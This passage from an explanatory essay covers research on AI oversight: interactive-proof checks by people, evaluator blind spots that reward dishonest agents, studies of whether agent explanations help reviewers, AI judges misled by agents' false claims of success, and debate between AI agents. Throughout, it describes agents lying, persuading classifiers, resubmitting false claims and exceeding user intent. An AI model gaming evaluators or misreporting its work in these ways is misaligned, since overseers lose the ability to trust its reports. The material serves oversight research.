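The agent may still prove the wrong statement. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list, and the agent proves that its program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this too. The user also needed the output to contain the same items as the input, but the proof assistant can't detect that this requirement is missing. Someone has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the user meant, and the agent can try to persuade them in ordinary language that it does.

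*Self-Proving Models* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) applies proof systems to language models. The model answers a question and then has to convince a fixed, hand-specified verifier that the answer is correct. Soundness holds against any prover, so the model will rarely get a wrong answer accepted. Completeness is weaker because it is measured only on average over a range of questions, so the model may fail to prove some correct answers. For safety, it is sensible that soundness has the stronger guarantee.

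### When a person does the checking

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory to people, who, unlike programs, misread numbers and get tired. In its running example, an AI system writes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. To check this, the organiser lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap". She then repeatedly draws one at random, asks the system for the relevant records and compares them with the originals.

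Her review depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim can pass one check that she carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes a real check with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The overseer starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by q̄ each time a check passes. She accepts the claim if the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. She rejects it if any check fails or if she runs out of time first.

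Zhang and colleagues prove that she accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the system adapts its answers to everything she has asked. When the claim is false, each check multiplies her score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise sets it to zero, so the score never grows on average. Since it starts at 1, its chance of reaching 20 is at most one in twenty.

Their other main theorem is about true claims. If an honest system gives an adequate answer with probability at least a in each round, and K passes are enough for acceptance, then she accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ᴷ. Each extra check protects her against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail by accident.

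The table shows what these formulas give for δ = 5%, assuming that an honest system always answers adequately.

| Share of possible checks that a false claim fails | How often the person checks correctly | Checks needed | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | always | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 53% |
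| 1 in 20 | always | 59 | 4.8% | 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 98% | 60 | 4.9% | 30% |

If a false claim fails half of all possible checks, a handful of checks will usually catch it, and a careful person will still accept most true claims. But errors add up across checks, so someone who is right 90% of the time on each one may reject nearly half of all true claims.

When a false claim fails only one check in twenty, random checking is a poor method. With 20 requirements and one conflict, the organiser needs 59 random draws, because she often draws the same requirement twice. Going through the whole list once works better. If each of her checks is right 98% of the time, she misses the conflict at most 2% of the time and accepts at least 67% of conflict-free schedules.

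Zhang and colleagues work out a larger case, a ten-session schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who is right 90% of the time. She needs 332 passed checks if she picks every requirement at random. If she spends four rounds out of five on questions that the conversation suggests to her, and only one on a random requirement, she needs 1,663. Only the random checks have a guaranteed chance of finding a conflict, because the system's answers influence what looks suspicious to her.

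So a good check has to make a small fault visible in many places. Freivalds' test does this, because a single wrong entry shows up with half of the random lists. Most tasks don't have this property. If 40 of the 40,000 files in old_build are irreplaceable measurements, the programmer would have to open 2,995 random files to have a 95% chance of finding one of them.

Splitting a review into small checks can help even when a complete check is available. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a person who multiplies two 20 × 20 tables directly gets the right answer 93.8% of the time, and so could accept a false claim 6.2% of the time. With the same total effort, five of Freivalds' tests lower this to 3.3% and still accept at least 91% of true claims. But these figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. If the multiplication is somewhat easier, the direct method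 also meets the targets for both false and true claims.

Nobody has tested how reliably people carry out such checks. The theorems also require c to hold against every possible agent, including one that answers truthfully but presents the records so that they are hard to compare. An average success rate from a study wouldn't establish that. The 5% limit applies to one review of one claim. If an agent can revise and resubmit a false claim, with a 5% chance of success each time, it will probably get a version accepted within 14 attempts.

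Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another without any prescribed checks. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, or 9.1% when they told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and that the verifier was a smaller model, which is fairly good for plain conversation. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong ones without revision and only 25% of the right ones. The difference may be noise, but Haiku's acceptance clearly wasn't a sign that an answer was right.

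### What an overseer's mistakes teach

Most overseers have no proof system and reward the answers they believe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse what this can achieve. They call an answer *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most likely to be true. They contrast an honest agent with an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would mark as correct.

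If the evaluator is always right, rewards can make honesty the best strategy, even for an agent that is unsure of the facts. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen and earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review later confirms. The referee can't do better than to make the call he thinks is most likely correct, though he will sometimes be wrong.

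The kind of mistakes an evaluator makes matters more than the number. Suppose an agent has to say whether a piece of code is correct, and an engineer grades its answers.

- One engineer is distracted and marks 20% of answers wrongly at random. An honest answer earns the reward 80% of the time and a dishonest one 20%, so honesty is always better.
- Another engineer is right about everything except one type of bug, which she never notices. It occurs in 5% of the code. On those pieces, answering "faulty" earns nothing and answering "correct" earns the full reward.

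The agent learns to lie to the second engineer, even though she is right far more often than the distracted one. An honest agent earns an average reward of 0.95 with her, while an agent that has learned to recognise her blind spot earns 1. The distracted engineer's mistakes follow no pattern that an agent could learn to exploit.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a mistake *learnable* if the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent fully capable of earning the reward is dishonest. An occasional mistake isn't learnable. If the second engineer missed the bug only 40% of the time, the agent would still earn more by being honest.

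Whether an overseer's errors are noise depends on what the agent can predict. The distracted engineer's mistakes might depend on the time of day or the length of the code, and an agent that could detect this would learn to exploit them. An overseer's random errors can therefore become systematic as agents improve, even if the overseer doesn't change.

The theorem behind the paper's title covers training with perfect feedback. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but would make some on other questions, such as code with subtler bugs than any in the training data. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward. If nothing else in the training method favours one over the other, it may produce either, and they will differ on exactly the questions the evaluator would get wrong.

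The title is stronger than this result. The theorem shows only that such training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, and it gives no probability. In practice, training also favours solutions with other properties, such as simplicity, and nobody knows whether this makes honesty more likely. The theorem also assumes that training depends only on the agent's behaviour. A method that examines the agent's internal states, like the extractors that turn them into text, might tell the two agents apart.

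The theorem also doesn't apply if the evaluator never makes a mistake. A proof assistant comes close to this when the only question is whether a formal proof is valid. For such questions, an agent that says whatever the evaluator would accept also says what is true.

### Actions without such checks

Zhang and colleagues list several kinds of task that their guarantees don't cover. Some may have no settled right answer, such as creative work, contested judgements and finding out what someone prefers. Others have a right answer but no available evidence, or involve claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. Checking a claim against a source also shows only that the agent reported the source correctly, and the source may be wrong.

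That rules out much of what people ask agents to do. For most everyday actions, an overseer can check some parts but has only the agent's word for the rest.

| Action | What the overseer can check | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a directory | Whether a rebuild recreates every file | That nobody will miss it |
| Change some code | Whether it passes tests she chose | That it does what the user meant in every case |
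| Reply to an angry customer | Whether the refund follows the company's rules | That the tone is right |
| Recommend a job applicant | Dates, degrees and references | That the applicant will do well |
| Block some network traffic | Which addresses it came from | That it was an attack |

The parts of an explanation that an overseer can check may make the rest seem more reliable than it is. An agent might tell a programmer that the directory old_build takes up 40 GB, that its files haven't changed since June and that no script in the project refers to it, so nobody needs it. The programmer can confirm each of the three facts in a minute, but those checks don't test whether anyone needs the directory, which is what she has to know to decide whether to delete it.

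## Does seeing the agent's explanation help an overseer catch wrong actions?

If an agent proposes deleting ten directories, its explanation might help a programmer spot the one she should keep, or it might just make her more willing to delete all ten. Experiments have found both effects. None of these experiments used agents trained to convince their overseers, so the results show only the effect of reading an explanation.

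Explanations have helped most when they led people to evidence they could judge for themselves. When people also saw an AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to agree with the AI more, including when it was wrong.

### People overseeing agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality, but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

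Most participants tried to check the code, going beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. Their tests produced evidence of the fault in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. In 23 cases they made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero.

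Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary what the agent told people, so their experiment can't show whether explanations help, but it suggests what a helpful one would contain. The agent said "All checks pass", which was true and gave participants no reason to look further. If it had said "I haven't tested refunds", they would have known where to look. Advanced programmers also fixed more of the hidden faults than beginners did (57% against 17%), though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

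Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, a description of each step, screenshots and summaries. In the first of three studies, each with 12 people, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed.

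The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough, because each format came with different tasks. Many participants explained that they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out every step correctly.

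In the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's ordinary record and linked each item to the relevant screenshots. Correct judgements rose only from 73% to 77%, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. However, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 without it. The green check marks may have contributed to this, because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record said it had been met, even if the record was wrong, so some ticks repeated the agent's mistakes.

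### Reasons and evidence

These studies compared different explanations, but none had a group that saw no explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) included such a group in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people.

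| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

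Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures don't quite support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4, so it seems to have been both persuasive and somewhat informative. People who saw arguments on both sides were the least likely to accept wrong answers. Their acceptance rate was 7 points lower than that of people who saw only the answer, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and a difference of about one standard error could easily be chance.

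People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided the answer was right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. An overseer's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore a poor measure of how much she learned from it.

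The best evidence that the *kind* of explanation matters comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). In it, people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

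Jain and colleagues then looked at the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so people had good reason not to defer to it. Separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of its output:

- People who saw nothing from the AI were right 69.3% of the time.
- People who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. No other version improved accuracy significantly.
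- People who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so overall they gained little.

The quotations helped when the AI was right, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. An AI can find the right web page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and someone who sees only the page can draw a better one. The software also guaranteed that the quotations came from the web pages, which made them much harder to fake than an argument. But the AI still chose which passages to quote, and a biased selection could mislead.

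Even this benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool had improved their unaided accuracy over the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. So a developer who tests an explanation only on beginners can't assume it will still help them once they have experience.

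*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, found that those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the underlying evidence. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an AI's explanations most influence the people least likely to check them.

Earlier experiments found much the same. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), people decided with an AI's help whether product reviews were positive. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw one of several kinds of explanation, including some written by human experts. According to a reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, none of the explanations changed accuracy by more than about two percentage points. Palod and colleagues say the original study found that explanations made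 people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was correct.

Si and colleagues (2024) put their main finding in their title, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Jain and colleagues recount that showing people retrieved text avoided overreliance in that study too. Explaining both sides also reduced overreliance, but made people more likely to reject the AI's advice when it was right.

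Another approach is to change when people see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that overreliance fell when people had to engage with a problem first, for example by making their own decision before they saw the AI's. This makes sense for a doctor with one difficult case, but a programmer who had to work out her own answer before every command would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

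### Measuring how much an explanation could help

If an explanation makes no difference in an experiment, it may have been a bad explanation, or there may have been little for any explanation to add. *Explanations are a Means to an End* offers a way to tell these two possibilities apart. Let R(S) be the best average result that a perfectly rational overseer could achieve if she learned only S about each case. She knows how often each situation occurs and always picks the action with the highest expected value.

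In the directory example, a harmless deletion is worth 1, one that destroys measurements −10 and a refusal 0, and one directory in ten holds measurements. The calculation has four steps:

1. If the overseer learns nothing about the case, she does best to refuse every time, so R(nothing) = 0.
2. If she knows everything about the situation, x, she approves the harmless deletions and refuses the rest, so R(x) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The difference, R(x) − R(nothing), is the most that any use of the information could gain.
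3. Real overseers already know something. Let h be the decision a person makes without the explanation. R(x) − R(h) is then what remains for an explanation to add.
4. The last step is an experiment. Researchers show the explanation to a random half of the participants and measure how much better or worse their decisions are on average.

Suppose the programmer recognises half of the directories that hold measurements. She refuses to delete those and approves the rest, so her average result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.4. Recognising all of them would raise her average by 0.5.

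Suppose the agent's explanation also mentions the measurements in half of the directories that contain any. Used alone, it would also be worth 0.4. If it mentions them in the directories she already recognises, it adds nothing. If it mentions them in the other half, she can avoid every harmful deletion and her average rises to 0.9, although the explanation is no more accurate than in the first case.

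If the agent always writes "completely safe", its explanation is worth 0 in theory. But in an experiment, the explanation could persuade her to approve every deletion, including those she would have refused, which would lower her average from 0.4 to −0.1. Comparing the theoretical value with the measured effect therefore helps distinguish an uninformative explanation from one that people use badly.

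This also helps explain some older results. In the product-review experiment, most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The researchers could have learned this in advance by testing people without explanations. In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, which people did badly without help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting *random* words improved it by 7, so much of the gain may have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted.

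The method requires researchers to know the right answer in each test case, which is easy for old product reviews but often hard for an agent's actions. Also, R(x) is an upper limit only if x includes everything relevant that the agent knows. For example, the call number of a copied novel could help the overseer do much better than she could with the text alone.

### Does an explanation have to be verifiable?

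Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only if it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. This would explain why quotations helped Google's fact-checkers more than reasoning did, and why seeing a reasonable-looking process didn't help people notice a guessed ticket price.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* disagrees, arguing that an explanation can also help by getting people to make better use of what they already know. For example, an agent might write, "I am often wrong about directories with 'old' in their names." The programmer can't verify this from the directory in front of her, but the warning might get her to look inside.

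This objection is right about an agent whose explanations stay the same. However, the calculation assumes a fixed relation between explanations and facts, and training can change that relation. An agent rewarded for approval would soon stop writing that warning, whereas a claim that the overseer checks is harder to corrupt. So an explanation can help without being verifiable, but verifiability matters much more once the overseer's approval is also the agent's reward.

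Verifying also takes time. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time would have gone into the repair itself, but an overseer with hundreds of actions to review can't spend ten minutes on each.

### AI judges

An agent's own account can mislead AI judges too, even though they don't get tired. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies *false success*, in which an agent claims to have completed a task that it failed. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has processed a refund when the database has no record of one. The study used 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the database. Agents failed in 1,730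 of the runs and claimed success in 616 of those.

Advani had five AI models read a sample of 295 runs and judge whether the agent had completed its task. Advani scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. The best combination of judge and instructions scored only 0.64, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent hadn't seen, did not help. The judges included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old models, so current ones may do better.

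The agents' confident closing messages were part of the problem. When Advani removed the final message, four of the five judges improved a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.58 to 0.64 and o3-mini from 0.48 to 0.55, while DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse.

A more worrying result came from comparing pairs of failed runs, where the agent admitted in one that it couldn't complete the task and claimed success in the other. The judges rated the honest run as the more likely failure between 70% and 82% of the time. An agent rewarded with these scores would score higher by claiming success than by admitting failure. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) likewise found that the style of an agent's reasoning alone could raise its judged success rate about 20 percentage points above its true one.

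However, hiding the agent's words does not make a weak judge good. Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, a set of tasks with apps for email, shopping and music, and showed them only the commands the agent had sent. The best score was 0.54. The judges seemed to treat a long, complicated list of commands as a sign of success, even if the agent had only read data and changed nothing.

Advani got better results with a much simpler method, a small statistical classifier trained on the words and phrases in each run. It scored about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge, but half of its flags were false alarms. The classifier also depended on how these particular agents wrote. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of both the classifier and the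 judges changed in 20–25% of cases. A developer can use such a classifier to choose which runs to review, but it would be risky to reward agents for getting past it.

Agents may also make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result. False successes made up nearly half of all failures in the airline and shopping tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. Advani is rightly cautious about this, since the telecom tasks differed in other ways too.

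### What approval systems let the approver read

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer AI reviewers that can take over much of the work of approving their coding agents' actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of the commands and its tools' results. Anthropic says it removes the agent's messages "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". For example, the agent might claim that a target definitely belongs to it, or that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. Removing the tools' results also protects the classifier from hostile instructions hidden in files and web pages.

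Anthropic tested this choice. When the classifier could read the agent's messages and the tools' results, it did worse on a set of real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the decision. But the test added the messages and the results together, so it doesn't show how much harm the explanations did alone. When the classifier saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

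OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is a second agent. According to *Auto-review*, it replaces manual approval when the main agent asks to cross the boundary of its sandbox, the restricted environment it works in. OpenAI says the reviewer considers what the user wanted, the setting in which the agent is working, the security rules that apply and what the action would probably do. How far the reviewer relies on Codex's one-sentence justification matters a great deal, because that sentence might explain an odd but harmless command or might be the kind of rationalisation that Anthropic removes.

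Both companies moved away from human approval partly because people approve so many actions. OpenAI says users approve commands they don't fully understand because of fatigue and lack of expertise, and it found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Still, the gap is very large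 and suggests that an approver can catch most clearly dangerous commands without reading the agent's justification for them.

The classifier does worse when the danger depends on what the user wanted. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An explanation from the agent would do little to fix this, because the agent has itself misread the request.

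A classifier that can't see the agent's account sometimes lacks facts it needs to judge an action. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The agent could explain where the name came from, but the classifier would then have to trust the explanation or check it. Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with simulated attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by adding context of this kind. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

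## Why might an opposing agent make explanations more honest?

An agent rewarded for approval gains nothing by mentioning the June measurements in old_build. An overseer can ignore the agent's account, as Claude Code's classifier does, but then she doesn't learn what the agent knows. She could instead let the agent make its case, and reward a second agent for pointing out what the first one left out.

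In *Human arguments and AI control*, an early Arbital post, Christiano suggested using an opposing agent to make explanations more honest. He wanted to call an action good if he would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. AI systems trained only to be compelling would write the explanation, so he could not assume that they were honest. He imagined a user consulting experts who care about neither her nor the truth, such as an undergraduate predicting the result of an experiment with help from physicists. The user has little time and knows little about the subject, but she decides what the experts are rewarded for. She could ask one expert for a recommendation, ask a second to argue against it, and reward the more persuasive one.

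### Advocates who can hide facts but not invent them

Christiano knew of no literature on the question, but economists had studied a version of it. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) whether competition between interested parties brings out the facts that a decision-maker needs. As in Milgrom's earlier work on salesmen, the parties can withhold facts but can't misreport them. A buyer gets a one-sided picture if he takes a single salesman's account at face value instead of assuming that the facts left out are unfavourable.

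Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition can protect even this naive buyer if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This means that for any wrong decision she might be about to make, at least one party prefers the decision she would make with all the facts, and so gains by showing them to her. Competition is generally not enough without such opposition. For example, two salesmen who earn the same commission would both keep quiet about a fault.

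An opponent also helps an overseer who has little time to read. In the earlier example of a code change with ten test results, three passes picked by the agent left the change only 51% likely to be sound. Suppose an opponent can then show her up to three failures. If it finds three, the change is only 7% likely to be sound, and if it finds fewer, the change is 94% likely to be sound. She reads at most six results, and her verdict is better than if she had picked three tests at random.

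An opposing agent makes explanations more honest only if it knows the relevant facts and neither agent can lie. A developer who sets the agents' rewards can easily give them opposed interests, but stopping them from lying is much harder because most of what an agent writes can't be checked the way a test result can.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to use the opponent for this too. They were then at OpenAI, and they described a game for training agents:

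1. Two agents see a question, such as what to do about a full disk.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which agent won.

The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, so the agents could collude by telling consistent lies. Under a zero-sum reward, an agent always gains by exposing the other's lies.

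Unlike lawyers, the agents don't have to defend a side they were given. The judge could simply be told to choose the agent "who said the most useful true thing". After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the answer from step 2.

Suppose the first agent proposes deleting the directory old_build. The second objects that it holds the only copy of the June measurements, and the programmer, who is judging, now leans towards refusing. The first agent replies that a nightly job copies those measurements to a server, so she leans towards approving. The second replies that the job has failed every night since 3 June, and points to a line in the server's log. She reads that line and can tell which agent is right.

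She has not searched the 40 GB of files, tried a rebuild or asked whether a colleague's script reads from the directory. The second agent could have raised any of these points, but it chose the one it expected to win with. A debate therefore follows a single branch of a much larger tree of arguments. If every claim rests on ten others, there are a million claims six levels below the first, and the debate reaches only one of them.

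This only works under rules that would be strange in an ordinary discussion. If the first agent answers the objection by proposing to move the directory, it loses, because the objection defeated its original answer. The debate should also continue until the losing agent has nothing left to say that would change the mind of the programmer judging it. Her feeling sure isn't a reason to stop, since she might have felt sure after the second statement and again after the third. The method isn't working if the last statement still changes her mind every time, however long the debates are, and researchers can measure whether this happens.

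Irving and colleagues rest their argument for honesty on the claim that keeping up a lie in this game is harder than refuting it. A lie has to fit every related fact, so the opponent can refute it by finding one that it doesn't fit. In their example, two players can see a photograph of a cat and the judge can't. The honest player points out the cat's green eye. The other player, who has to claim that the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player then asks why there is no green just above or below it. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie to the judge once the players knew how to play.

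If the claim holds, each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. But Irving and colleagues say the claim has to be tested in each setting, and telling cats from dogs is an easy case. A lie about whether a job applicant will do well has to fit far fewer facts.

### What a limited judge can settle

The claim has a mathematical counterpart, in which a computer program with limited time replaces the human judge. How much she can settle depends on who helps her:

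| Help for the judge | Questions she can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those she can work out herself in a reasonable time | P |
| One agent that gives her a text | Those where a "yes" has a certificate she can check | NP |
| Two agents, one statement each | Whether some proposal survives every possible objection | Σ₂P |
| Two agents, many statements each | Those a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took astronomically long | PSPACE |

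"Reasonable" here means the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists widely believe that each row includes questions that the row above doesn't.

Counting prime numbers shows where the extra power comes from. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose an agent claims there are 78,500. The judge can test whether a single number is prime, but she doesn't have time to test a million of them. In a debate, the agent also has to say how many of the primes are below 500,000. If it gives the correct figure, 41,538, its count for the upper half must be wrong, so the opponent chooses that half. The agent then has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge can then reject the false total after one subtraction per round and a single test.

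The theorem assumes that both agents always find the best move, however much computation that takes, and that the judge never gets her small step wrong. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real agents to answer every question in PSPACE, but they take it as a sign that the judge's own ability need not limit what she can supervise.

The table also understates what one agent can do. If the judge can ask random questions, as in the interactive proofs described earlier, a single prover is enough for everything in PSPACE. An opponent becomes more important when some steps depend on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. A verifier can ask people about the clause, but it has no formula for their answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the well-known theorems about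 single provers fail here, while competing provers still allow efficient checking. But an opponent isn't always necessary even here, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations of this kind.

### Six pixels

In 2018, language models were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time, and then used it as the judge. A second judge, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time.

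In the debate, two players could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. They took turns revealing one pixel each, and the judge chose whichever digit looked more likely. The researchers counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The honest player still won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four. When the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%, so requiring that commitment helped the honest player considerably.

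This experiment is closer to Milgrom and Roberts's setting than to a debate in words, because neither player could misreport a pixel. The players also used a search program that could run the judge's network thousands of times before each move, rather than learning to debate. The researchers compared debate with random pixels, so the result doesn't show how much adding an opponent improves on a single honest advocate.

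The liar won mostly by falsely claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9, such as by passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think the cause was a rule that players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. To refute an 8, the honest player needed to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, which the rule didn't allow. So an honest agent can lose a debate because it can't show the judge the evidence that would settle it.

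### Errors that neither side can find

A more serious problem arises when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where the error is. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

Suppose an agent claims that RSA-2048, a number nobody has factored, is prime, and the judge can't follow the quick test that shows it isn't. Both agents can run the test, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The agent divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, and the opponent has to say which. The agent then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and so on. To win, the opponent has to choose a range that contains a factor at every step, which requires finding the factor. The agent doesn't know where the error is either, but it can defend its claim without knowing.

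The judge can't solve this with a different rule. If she accepts every argument in which the opponent fails to find an error, false claims like this one win, but if she rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists there is an error somewhere, an agent with a long, correct argument loses.

The same thing can happen with an agent's actions. An argument that a large code change is safe might split into ten subclaims, each of which splits into ten more, and each of those into another ten, which makes a thousand claims at the bottom. Suppose one of them is false and nobody knows which. An opponent that picks a branch at random at each level will expose the error in one debate out of a thousand, and training will reward the bad change in the other 999. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to confuse people, since the problem arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

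### Writing out every step

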